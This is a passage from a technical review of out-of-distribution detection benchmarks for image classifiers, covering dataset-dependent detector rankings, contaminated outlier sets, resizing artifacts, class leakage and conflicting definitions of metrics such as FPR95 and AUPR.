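The ranking of detectors also changes between datasets in the collection's wider family. Zhang, Deng and Zheng tested six more outlier datasets, with thresholds that accept 95% of CIFAR-10 inliers. On images from patients with ischemia, ODIN wrongly accepted 26.8% of outliers and the energy score 53.6%. On potato leaves, the energy score did better, accepting 45.1% compared with ODIN's 52.4%. ODIN did better on four of the six datasets.

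Outlier datasets vary widely in difficulty, even when researchers selected the outliers to be difficult. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) assembled 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its classes. They tested 21 detectors on a large classifier. The best detector for their photographs accepted 3.8 times as large a share of outliers as the best detector for NINCO, an earlier hand-checked set.

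### What an average hides

Papers often reduce such results to a mean. *RankOOD*, for example, summarises 34 methods by average performance on near and far outliers and puts the figures for individual datasets in an appendix, as *RankOOD* (2025) explains, for brevity. The difference between two means is the mean of the differences:

mean(A) − mean(B) = (1/n) Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)

One large lead can therefore cancel many small ones. Here are invented AUROC figures for two methods:

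| Outlier dataset | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard 1 | 78 | 74 |
| Hard 2 | 80 | 77 |
| Hard 3 | 82 | 80 |
| Mean of the three hard datasets | 80.0 | 77.0 |
| Easy | 84 | 99 |
| Mean of all four | 81.0 | 82.5 |

If method A beats method B on every hard dataset, by nine points in total, adding one easy dataset on which B leads by 15 points puts B first. Restoring A's lead would then take three more hard datasets on which A leads by three points each. The ranking therefore depends on how many easy and hard datasets the test includes, which researchers usually decide by habit or availability.

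The same thing happens with real data. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven zero-shot detectors, which need no classifier trained on the inliers. They instead use a vision-language model such as CLIP, which measures how well an image matches each class name. These results for four of the detectors show the percentage of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of inliers (lower is better). MCM is a form of maximum softmax probability for such models, and NegLabel also compares the image with a long list of unrelated words.

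| Inliers | MCM | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 61 | 75 | 96 | 47 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 23 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83 | 65 | 39 | 89 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 32 | 24 | 0 | 70 |
| Mean over 16 inlier datasets | 55.8 | 51.3 | 34.9 | 36.5 |

Mahalanobis has the best mean, but without MNIST its mean would be 37.3, and NegLabel would have the best mean at 34.3. Anyone who chose Mahalanobis for ImageNet because of its mean would accept 96% of outliers.

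Weighting the datasets differently can also change which method wins. In another test, De la Jara and colleagues used two versions of ImageNet, the two CIFAR datasets and MNIST as inliers. With a plain mean, maximum logit beats Mahalanobis, 43.6 to 47.9 (lower is better). They prefer to average within each dataset family first, so that MNIST counts for a third of the total, and then Mahalanobis is slightly ahead, 40.0 to 40.2.

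### Do rankings carry over to new datasets?

Each of the seven zero-shot detectors accepted more than 80% of outliers for at least one inlier dataset. When De la Jara and colleagues changed only the vision-language model, the best detector changed in seven of 13 cases. Resampling the images suggested that most of the winners had clear leads.

They attribute this to detectors keeping different parts of the same information. Maximum logit uses the absolute strength of the best match, while MCM is a softmax score and so mainly uses how far the best match stands out from the rest. With a thousand varied class names, an inlier image usually matches one name much better than the others, which suits MCM. For bird species, the absolute strength of the match separates inliers from outliers almost perfectly, but MCM discards it. In many of the tests, some outliers may belong to inlier classes, so the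 exact error rates are less trustworthy than the general pattern.

The best method also varies with the test dataset for trained classifiers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, sorted outlier datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the inliers in CLIP's features. On convolutional networks, scores that measure the gap between the leading classes did best on near outliers, and scores that use the geometry of the features became more competitive on farther ones. On vision transformers, a third family of scores did best. Their metrics also count the classifier's own mistakes, so these rankings can't be compared directly with AUROC rankings.

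They rank the detectors within each test instead of averaging scores, which stops one extreme dataset from deciding the result. They then use significance tests to find the group of detectors that do not differ significantly from the winner. However, ranks ignore the size of a gap, so losing by a tenth of a point counts as much as losing by thirty points.

By 2026, few researchers in the field would claim that one method always wins. *MOOD* (2026), a materials science benchmark, describes the image literature as now agreeing that no detector dominates. The OpenOOD benchmarks had already led to that conclusion, and Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) reached it too in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, using 21 detectors and eight outlier datasets.

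It is less clear whether anyone can predict which detector will suit a new problem. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a model to recommend detectors from the geometry of a classifier's features, without using outliers. Its recommendations cut the average shortfall from the best available choice by 55–80% compared with always using the strongest single detector. They tested it on a new network architecture but on the same inlier datasets, so they did not show whether it works for new kinds of images.

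De la Jara and colleagues instead combine both kinds of evidence and reject an image if either is unusual. For five detectors that use only class names, this reduced the gap between the best and the worst from 29.9 points to 3.3. However, they had developed the rule on the same five inlier datasets. When they applied it to MCM on two other vision-language models, it made five of the ten results worse. They advise reporting the worst dataset as well as the mean, and testing again whenever the inliers or the model changes.

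## Are the outliers in the test sets really outliers?

Researchers seldom collect images specifically to serve as outliers. They usually take an existing dataset, drop the classes whose names match an inlier class, and label everything left as an outlier. The comparisons so far assume that these labels are correct, but some of the images still show an inlier class. Others carry traces of processing, such as resizing, that distinguish them from inliers regardless of what they show. Occasionally, the "outlier" class is one that the classifier saw in training.

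### Inlier objects in ImageNet's outlier sets

ImageNet-1K, the usual large inlier dataset, has 1,000 classes, so photographs that show none of them are hard to find. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each commonly used outlier set for ImageNet-1K objects. They counted an image as an inlier if any inlier class appeared in it, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases. Several of the outlier sets come from ImageNet-21K, which also contains ImageNet-1K.

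| Outlier set | Source | Images showing an inlier class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Photographs of scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | Wildlife photographs | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| C-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | An earlier ImageNet competition | 26.9% |
| Textures | Photographs of patterns | 25.6% |
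| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Open Images | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | Wildlife photographs | 2.5% |

A sample of 400 gives a margin of error of about five percentage points for the largest shares, so Places and Species almost certainly contain more inliers than outliers.

Part of the contamination comes from whole classes that overlap with ImageNet's. Places includes hayfields, and ImageNet has a class for hay. The largest group in Species, fungi, largely coincides with ImageNet's mushroom class. The rest comes from individual images, such as a picture of the sky with a plane in it, a table knife next to a plate, or a striped texture that is a zebra. Dropping classes by name cannot remove these images. After other researchers removed four overlapping classes from Textures, such as "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", 20% of the remaining images still showed an ImageNet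 class.

### What contamination does to the scores

Suppose that a share c of the outlier set scores exactly like inliers, and that the detector is otherwise perfect. A random image from the outlier set is then a real outlier with probability 1 − c and scores higher than any inlier. With probability c it is an inlier in disguise, and it beats a random inlier half the time. The AUROC is therefore

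(1 − c) × 1 + c × ½ = 1 − c/2.

FPR95 depends on which class is positive. Suppose a fraction c of the outlier test set consists of disguised inliers, and the detector separates real outliers from inliers perfectly. If outliers are positive, the detector must flag 95% of the outlier set. Real outliers make up only 1 − c of that set, so if c is above 5%, the detector must also flag (c − 0.05)/c of the disguised inliers. These score like other inliers, so the false positive rate on the inlier test set is also (c − 0.05)/c. If inliers are positive, the detector accepts 95% of inliers, including 95% of the disguised ones, so the false positive rate is 0.95c.

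| Share of inliers in the outlier set | Best possible AUROC | FPR95, outliers positive | FPR95, inliers positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (iNaturalist plants) | 98.8% | 0% | 2.4% |
| 4.9% (OpenImage-O) | 97.6% | 0% | 4.7% |
| 12% | 94.0% | 58% | 11.4% |
| 20.2% (ImageNet-O) | 89.9% | 75% | 19.2% |
| 41.6% (SSB-hard) | 79.2% | 88% | 39.5% |
| 59.5% (Places) | 70.3% | 92% | 56.5% |

At 12% contamination, a flawless detector loses six points of AUROC, but its FPR95 can rise from 0 to 58%.

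For an imperfect detector with a true AUROC of A, the measured value is (1 − c)A + c/2. Contamination therefore multiplies the gap between two detectors by 1 − c. On Places, it would reduce a true lead of ten points to four.

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured this compression on a vision transformer by removing the contaminated images from their samples. With a threshold that accepts 95% of inliers, the share of Species outliers accepted fell by 25.6 percentage points for maximum softmax probability and 33.2 for Mahalanobis. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. Contamination had therefore made Mahalanobis's advantage over maximum softmax probability look smaller on both datasets.

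Contamination can also reverse a ranking, because a better classifier is more likely to recognise the inlier object. One Places image shows a desert road with a pole, which is an ImageNet class, beside it. The vision transformer recognised the pole with high confidence, which the test counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole and had low confidence, which the test counted as a correct outlier detection.

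Suppose half the images in an outlier set show inlier objects. Detector A accepts 90% of those images and 20% of the real outliers, while detector B accepts 60% and 40%. A is better on both halves, but it scores worse on the test because it accepts 55% of the whole set and B accepts only 50%.

### Cats and dogs in Tiny ImageNet

The small CIFAR datasets have the same problem. Tiny ImageNet, a standard outlier set for CIFAR-10, has 200 classes, which include Egyptian cats, Chihuahuas and golden retrievers. CIFAR-10 has classes for cats and dogs. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, matched the classes of the two datasets and then searched the other classes by hand for images with inlier objects. They put the overlap at around 15%. The counts for their benchmark in *Adaptive Hierarchical Graph Cut for Multi-granularity Out-of-distribution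 Detection* (2024) are slightly lower:

| Outlier set | Images | Show a CIFAR-10 class | Show a CIFAR-100 class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 (12.1%) | 2,502 (25.0%) |
| Places365 | 36,500 | 1,305 (3.6%) | 2,727 (7.5%) |
| LSUN | 10,000 | 2 (0.02%) | 2,429 (24.3%) |

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 for this reason. They use the same far outliers for CIFAR-100 as for CIFAR-10. If the counts above are right, at least 1,422 of the 35,195 remaining Places365 images, or 4%, still show a CIFAR-100 class.

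Older tests often used the full sets. Henriksson and colleagues (2022) scaled down all 10,000 Tiny ImageNet validation images and do not mention removing overlapping classes. If 12% of those images had scored like CIFAR-10 images, no detector could have had an FPR95 below 58%. But maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 of 46.3% on one of the wide residual networks, so it must have scored some of the cats and dogs as more unusual than CIFAR-10 images. The formulas describe a detector that responds only to an image's content, but real detectors also respond to its source.

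Yang and colleagues found a much more extreme case when they tested three published DenseNet models with CIFAR-10 as inliers and Tiny ImageNet as outliers. They compared the original split with a new one that counts Tiny ImageNet's images of cats, dogs and other CIFAR-10 classes as inliers. One of the models uses MCD, a method that trains two classifiers to disagree on outliers.

| Method | AUROC, original split | AUROC, new split | FPR95, original split | FPR95, new split |
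|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 99.9 | 88.9 | 0.01 | 68.6 |
| ODIN | 99.8 | 88.8 | 0.46 | 55.0 |
| Energy | 99.5 | 90.4 | 1.56 | 50.6 |

The order of the methods reverses completely under FPR95. The original scores alone should have raised suspicion, because with 12% contamination, a detector that responds only to content cannot exceed an AUROC of about 94%. A detector that scored 99.8% must have separated CIFAR's dogs from Tiny ImageNet's dogs by something other than content.

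### Traces of resizing

The two groups of dogs differ partly in how researchers shrank the pictures. CIFAR images measure 32 × 32 pixels, so researchers have to crop or resize larger outlier images. Liang and colleagues made cropped and resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN for their ODIN experiments, and other researchers adopted the files.

According to *CSI* (2020), a paper on novelty detection, the resized files contain artificial noise from a faulty resizing operation. The paper tests how much this noise gives away, using a score that involves no neural network. For each image x, it adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

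TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², over all pairs of neighbouring pixels i and j.

The outlier score is the distance between TV(x) and its average over the training images. Images much rougher or smoother than a typical CIFAR-10 image get a high score. The paper also builds new versions of both sets with a correct resizing function.

| Outliers for CIFAR-10 | AUROC of the smoothness score (%) |
|---|---|
| LSUN, original resized files | 95.70 |
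| ImageNet, original resized files | 90.53 |
| SVHN | 85.88 |
| LSUN, new version | 44.13 |
| ImageNet, new version | 52.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.14 |

On the resized LSUN files, this simple score does better than some well-known detectors. In *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022), a wide residual network tested on resized LSUN reaches an AUROC of 91.37 with maximum softmax probability, 94.57 with ODIN and 94.24 with energy. The new versions in *CSI* contain a different selection of images, so resizing may not explain the whole drop to chance level.

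*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* removes that doubt by shrinking the same 10,000 LSUN images in several ways. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one original pixel for each new pixel and discards the rest, which leaves jagged edges. Bilinear and bicubic resizing blend neighbouring pixels. The figures below are the percentages of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 inliers. The Gram-matrix detector compares statistics of the network's internal features with those of the training images, and AMP is the paper's own method.

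| Detector | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 41.5 | 47.8 | 45.5 |
| Energy | 28.6 | 34.5 | 33.0 |
| Gram matrix | 1.8 | 46.2 | 49.0 |
| AMP | 7.1 | 13.0 | 13.9 |

The Gram-matrix detector drops from first place to last when only the resizing changes from nearest-neighbour to bicubic. With CIFAR-100 as inliers, its error rises from 38.7 to 77.6, but it stays ahead of the energy score and maximum softmax probability because their errors rise too.

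Detectors can react to image processing even when the network has learned nothing. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) applied seven detectors to five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has no familiar inputs, so a detector built on it should have an AUROC of about 0.5. But the detectors consistently scored blurred photographs as outliers and gave noisy ones lower outlier scores than normal photographs.

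Resized outlier sets are still common. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) uses resized versions of the scene datasets LSUN, Places365 and iSUN. A paper that uses resized sets needs to name the resizing method or, better, publish the resized files.

### An outlier class that the classifier has seen

A test can also fail because the classifier and detector were trained on the kind of input it counts as an outlier. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a July 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, reports such a case in a test on scanned documents. The test used memos as near outliers because they resemble other office documents, but the classifier had learned memos as one of its classes. The training memos were also in the "fit set", the examples from which the detectors learned what normal inputs look like. The detectors therefore correctly treated memos as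 familiar, but the test counted this as failure.

Balachandran then deleted the memos and retrained the classifier. The table gives AUROC averaged over five training runs. The perturbation detector, which the original test evaluated, measures how features change when parts of the network are switched off. The last column gives results for a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups, like the oracle of Li and colleagues.

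| Version of the test | Perturbation detector | Mahalanobis | KNN | Linear classifier with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memos in training and in the fit set | 0.326 | 0.555 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Memos removed and classifier retrained | 0.911 | 0.937 | 0.924 | 0.985 |

An earlier audit by Balachandran had reported the poor result on near outliers without identifying the leak.

The top row suggests a check that needs no retraining. The classifier has learned to tell memos from other documents, so a linear classifier trained with labels separates them perfectly, but the detectors cannot because memos are part of what they model as normal. Balachandran calls this combination a leakage fingerprint and flags it when the linear classifier reaches an AUROC of at least 0.95 and the better of Mahalanobis and KNN stays below 0.65. A new class that is merely hard to detect should fail the first condition.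 For example, newsgroup posts about Mac hardware were almost undetectable as outliers, but the linear classifier reached only 0.882 on them.

To validate the check, Balachandran fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and leaked classes on purpose. The check raised an alarm in 18 of 20 leaked settings and in one of 32 clean ones. Twenty of the clean settings had the same classifier and outlier class as a leaked setting and differed only in the fit set. The check raised no false alarms in those 20, which is good evidence that the fit set causes the effect. However, all 52 settings share four trained networks, so they provide little evidence about other networks. The check also performed poorly on the original memos when it used the classifier's ordinary features, raising an alarm in only two of five runs.

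Balachandran next audited 24 standard pairings of a trained network with an outlier dataset. The audit flagged only the ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100 as inliers and CIFAR-10 as outliers. Its values, 0.953 and 0.635, were both close to the thresholds, and Balachandran attributes them to the two datasets being hard to separate rather than to a leak. The audit therefore found no leak of this kind in the usual image tests.

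Despite that result, the outliers in those tests may not really be outliers. One pair that passed uses CIFAR-10 as inliers and STL-10 as outliers, which Tajwar and colleagues excluded because nine of the ten classes overlap. If nine tenths of the STL-10 images scored like inliers, the AUROC could not exceed 0.55. The better detector reached 0.77 on one network and 0.80 on the other, probably because it responded to differences between the two image collections. The fingerprint detects a trained class in the fit set but not familiar classes from another dataset.

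### What it costs to clean a test set

Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that building a clean and difficult outlier set requires checking the images by hand, because an automatic filter would need to solve the same out-of-distribution detection problem that the set is meant to test. Their set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes.

They first chose candidate classes, mostly from Species, and compared each with ImageNet's labels using dictionary definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia. They rejected a class if it fitted any keyword of an ImageNet label. For instance, ImageNet's orangutan label includes the scientific name of the Bornean species, but they excluded Sumatran orangutans too, because the word "orangutan" covers both. Then they looked at every image themselves, with a classifier's top five predictions displayed to remind them of the 1,000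 classes. They removed an image if an inlier object was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if the outlier itself was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks.

Detectors rank differently on NINCO than on the older sets. With one pre-trained vision transformer, the best detector on the older sets was ViM, which combines features and logits. On NINCO, Mahalanobis was best, and its variant relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth place to second. NINCO also contains different classes, so these changes cannot be attributed to cleaning alone.

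Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky object that a small set from other sources can differ from ImageNet in style as well as content, which gives detectors another shortcut. Their set, ImageNet-OOD, therefore takes its images from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K. They removed every class that is broader or narrower than an inlier class. They also removed all living things, because the biological categories overlap too irregularly. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle. They then spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes that people can tell apart from the inliers, rejecting pairs such as viola and violin. After another six hours reviewing images, they had a set of 31,807.

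The following AUROC figures compare both sets with OpenImage-O, an older and fairly clean set. The first two columns are averages over 13 convolutional networks, and the NINCO column is for one ResNet-50.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6 | 79.8 | 81.5 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 81.2 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 81.3 |
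| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 75.8 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 76.3 |

Maximum logit, energy and ViM beat the baseline by three to four points on OpenImage-O, but by less than one point on ImageNet-OOD and NINCO. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky attribute the lost advantage to the smaller covariate shift in ImageNet-OOD. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the advantage also disappears on NINCO, which comes mostly from other sources. Harder classes may be part of the reason. Not all newer methods fail on clean data, however. Relative Mahalanobis reaches 85.0 on NINCO with the same ResNet-50.

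At least 37 of NINCO's 64 classes come from wildlife photographs, while ImageNet-OOD has no classes of living things, so someone who needs to detect unknown animals would learn little from it. Both sets also leave out ambiguous cases, which a deployed system would still encounter.

Careful checking limits the size of a set. NINCO has about 92 images per class, so an error rate of 50% for a single class has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. ImageNet-OOD is much larger, but if one person reviewed all its images in those six hours, they spent about two thirds of a second on each. That may be long enough to notice a wrong label, but probably not a small inlier object in the background.

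Researchers also still use older test sets alongside the cleaned ones. OpenOOD v1.5 pairs NINCO with SSB-hard, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes ImageNet-O as a valuable benchmark alongside NINCO and ImageNet-OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues have published the 2,715 images that passed inspection in their samples of the older sets, and recommend that anyone who keeps those sets for comparison also report results on these images. They also ask for separate results on each NINCO class. The best combination on average, a vision transformer with Mahalanobis, still accepted as in-distribution 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often mistook for sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels.

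## What do the usual metrics and plots measure, and when do they disagree?

When the outlier set is contaminated, a detector's FPR95 can depend heavily on which class is treated as positive. Metrics can disagree just as much when every label is correct, because each depends on a different part of the detector's ranking.

Two invented detectors, tested on the same 100 inliers and 100 outliers, show how much the metrics can disagree. Detector A scores 90 of the outliers above every inlier but the other 10 below every inlier, so it can't catch those 10 without flagging all the inliers. Detector B scores 90 of the inliers below every outlier but the other 10 above every outlier, so it can catch all the outliers with only 10 false alarms.

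### The ROC curve and AUROC

Besides being the probability that a random outlier outscores a random inlier, AUROC is the average true positive rate over all false positive rates:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ TPR d(FPR) = P(s_out > s_in) + ½ P(s_out = s_in).

With detector A, 90 of the 100 outliers score higher than all 100 inliers, and the other 10 score higher than none. With detector B, every outlier scores higher than 90 inliers. For both detectors, the outlier has the higher score in 9,000 of the 10,000 outlier-inlier pairs, so both have an AUROC of 0.90.

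A's ROC curve rises straight up the left edge to a true positive rate of 90% and stays there until the far right. B's curve runs along the bottom to a false positive rate of 10%, then jumps to a true positive rate of 100%. If the system may reject at most 5% of inliers, A catches 90% of outliers and B catches none. If the limit is 10%, B catches them all.

AUROC averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates equally, so half of the weight goes to thresholds that reject more than half of the inliers. Few systems could run at such a threshold. For a camera that takes ten pictures a second, even a 5% false positive rate means one false alarm every two seconds on average.

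AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare detectors whose scores have different units, such as energies and probabilities. Class imbalance does not affect it, as *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) notes. The choice of positive class doesn't matter either, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of every score gives the same AUROC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out.

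Hendrycks and Gimpel also offer a scale for AUROC, which they call debatable and imprecise, with 90–100% as "excellent" and 80–90% as "good". Henriksson and colleagues (2019) tested maximum softmax probability on a VGG16 network, with CIFAR-10 as inliers and Tiny ImageNet as outliers. The method's AUROC of 85.7% is "good" on this scale, but it caught only 28.4% of outliers at the threshold that rejected 5% of inliers.

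### Two metrics called FPR95

FPR95 describes a single threshold t, and the positive class determines where that threshold is:

- Outliers positive: choose t so that the detector flags 95% of outliers. FPR95 is the share of inliers it also flags, P(s_in ≥ t).
- Inliers positive: choose t so that the detector accepts 95% of inliers. FPR95 is the share of outliers it also accepts, P(s_out < t).

Changing which class is positive reverses the FPR95 ranking of detectors A and B. With outliers positive, A has to catch five of the outliers in its blind spot, which means flagging every inlier. Its FPR95 is 100%, and B's is 10%. With inliers positive, A accepts 95 inliers along with the 10 outliers that score below them, so its FPR95 is 10%. B has to accept five of the inliers that score above all the outliers, and therefore every outlier, so its FPR95 is 100%.

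Some papers instead report the true negative rate at a true positive rate of 95%. This is one minus FPR95, so it has the same ambiguity, but higher values are better.

Both conventions are common. Inliers are the positive class in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017), *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018), the ODIN paper by Liang and colleagues, and the first version of OpenOOD. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of welding, also defines FPR95 this way. Outliers are the positive class in OpenOOD v1.5, both studies by Henriksson and colleagues, and *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, which follows the convention of the papers used for comparison.

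In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues say they follow Hendrycks and Gimpel in treating outliers as positive. But Hendrycks and Gimpel call the inliers positive when they describe their image tests, and they report the metrics that depend on this choice with each class as positive.

A clearer name than FPR95 would prevent mistakes. In the supplement to *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023), Averly and Chao write FPR(S-OOD)@TPR(ID)=95, where S-OOD means outliers with new classes, and note that other papers often shorten this to FPR95. Software can also help by requiring the user to specify the positive label, as the function in TorchUncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.classification.fpr* does.

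The inliers-positive version is closer to how someone would set up a detector, because choosing the threshold requires only inliers. The outliers-positive version requires a sample of the outliers that the system will meet, but it measures what fraction of inliers the system must reject to catch 95% of outliers, which a safety engineer may want to know.

Real results can resemble detector B. Liang and colleagues tested maximum softmax probability on a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100, with inliers positive:

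| Outliers | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 66.6 | 82.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 99.2 | 84.3 |

Noise is the harder case by FPR95 but the easier one by AUROC. One explanation is that the noise images all got similar outlier scores, higher than those of about 84% of inliers but lower than those of the other 16%. A threshold that accepts 95% of inliers would then accept nearly all the noise. If outliers were the positive class, the threshold would be set to detect 95% of the noise instead, and FPR95 would be only about 16%.

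### Detection error, TPR05 and FNR95

"Detection error" also has two meanings. Liang and colleagues use the average of the two error rates at the threshold that accepts 95% of inliers:

½ (1 − 0.95) + ½ FPR95 = 0.025 + ½ FPR95.

This is FPR95 on another scale, so reporting both adds nothing. DeVries and Taylor instead use the smallest average error at any threshold:

min over t of ½ [P(s_in ≥ t) + P(s_out < t)].

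Detection accuracy, in this sense, is one minus that minimum. Detectors A and B both have a minimum error of 5%, but by the first definition their errors are 7.5% and 52.5%. The minimum can never exceed 50%, because a detector that accepts everything has an average error of 50%. The table in Liang and colleagues' paper contains a detection error of 52.1% for the Gaussian noise above, so that figure can't be the minimum.

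The minimum is optimistic because finding the best threshold requires the test labels. It measures how well a single threshold could separate these particular inliers and outliers, but not whether anyone could find that threshold in advance.

Henriksson and colleagues proposed three more metrics in 2019, all with outliers positive. Here are their results for the softmax detector on VGG16, tested on 10,000 inliers and 10,000 outliers:

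| Metric | Definition | Result | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR05 | Share of outliers flagged when the detector flags 5% of inliers | 28.4% | 5% |
| P95 | Share of flagged inputs that are outliers when the detector flags 95% of outliers | 62.3% | 50% |
| FNR95 | Share of outliers accepted when the detector flags 95% of inliers | 0.22% | 5% |

TPR05 is one minus the FPR95 with inliers as positives, so that FPR95 is 71.6%. The FPR95 with outliers as positives can be calculated from P95. With equal numbers of inliers and outliers, P95 = 0.623 = 0.95 / (0.95 + FPR95), so this FPR95 is 57.5%. One paper could therefore report an FPR95 of 71.6% and another 57.5% for the same detector on the same images.

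FNR95 is the share of outliers that a detector still accepts when its threshold is set to reject 95% of inliers. That threshold is impractical for a deployed system, but the metric is meant to expose outliers that the detector treats as among the most ordinary inputs, which Henriksson and colleagues consider dangerous in safety-critical applications. FNR95 is 10% for detector A, which has such outliers, and 0% for detector B. The softmax detector did well on this metric, accepting only about 22 of the 10,000 outliers.

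### Precision and the ratio of inliers to outliers

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are outliers. Unlike the true and false positive rates, it depends on how common outliers are. If π is the share of outliers among all inputs, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

A detector that catches 90% of outliers and flags 5% of inliers has the following precision:

| Inliers per outlier | Precision |
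|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% |

With 100 inliers per outlier, about 85% of alarms are false, although the detector and its ROC curve are the same as in the first row. The P95 of 62.3% on VGG16 would fall to 1.6% at that ratio.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (the true positive rate), and AUPR is the area under it. Neither precision nor recall counts true negatives, which is why the curve puts more emphasis on the outliers, according to *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2020). That paper looks for outlier pixels within images.

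Precision leaves out true negatives, so easy inliers can make a ROC curve look better without making the alarms more reliable. A detector that flags 90 of 100 outlier pixels and 50 of 1,000 inlier pixels has a false positive rate of 5% and a precision of 64%. If the images also contain 9,000 pixels of clear sky, none of which the detector flags, the false positive rate falls to 0.5% but the precision is still 64%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers* (2018) also says that precision-recall curves can show differences that ROC curves hide on imbalanced data.

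A random detector's AUPR equals the share of positives, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without knowing that share and which class is positive. *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification* (2020) reports AUPR with each class as the positive for this reason. Hendrycks and Gimpel print the value for random guessing beside each result, and it is shown here in brackets. All figures are percentages, and the last row is for a network trained to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*.

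| Inliers / outliers | AUROC | AUPR, inliers positive | AUPR, outliers positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits / Gaussian noise | 90 | 90 (50) | 91 (50) |
| Handwritten digits / all five outlier sets together | 91 | 76 (20) | 98 (80) |
| *Wall Street Journal* / Twitter | 80 | 98 (92) | 41 (7.7) |

AUROC barely changes between the first two rows, but one AUPR falls by 14 points and the other rises by seven. Much of the change in AUPR must come from the class ratio, although the outliers also differ. In the last row, the AUPR of 98% is only six points above its baseline for random guessing, while the AUPR of 41% is more than five times its baseline.

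Many tests use equal numbers of inliers and outliers. Henriksson and colleagues omit the precision-recall curve for VGG16 because its test is balanced, and *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* omits AUPR for the same reason. But outliers may still be rarer in use than in the test. Someone who knows roughly how rare they will be can calculate the precision from the true and false positive rates at a point on the ROC curve, using the formula above.

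Zhang and colleagues formally define the goal of the task as minimising a closely related quantity, "open space risk". When there are equal numbers of inliers and outliers, this is the share of accepted inputs that are outliers. A detector could keep this risk low by accepting only a handful of very typical inliers, so the measure isn't enough on its own. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers more often use metrics such as AUROC.

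### How one method can gain and lose at once

These are all the metrics for the two invented detectors. Here we compute AUPR by going down the ranking from the top and averaging the precision at each positive input.

| Metric | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Minimum detection error | 5% | 5% |
| FPR95, outliers positive | 100% | 10% |
| AUPR, inliers positive | 0.76 | 0.95 |
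| P95 | 49% | 90% |
| FNR95 | 10% | 0% |
| FPR95, inliers positive | 10% | 100% |
| AUPR, outliers positive | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| TPR05 | 90% | 0% |

All but the first two metrics fall into two groups. B does better on FPR95 with outliers positive, AUPR with inliers positive, P95 and FNR95, because these depend heavily on the outliers that look most like inliers. A does better on the last three, because they depend heavily on the inliers that look most like outliers. FPR95 and AUPR can therefore rank A and B differently even with the same positive class.

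This pattern helps to explain some odd results for ODIN. Liang and colleagues compared it with maximum softmax probability on a wide residual network with 28 layers, using CIFAR-10 as inliers and the resized version of Tiny ImageNet as outliers:

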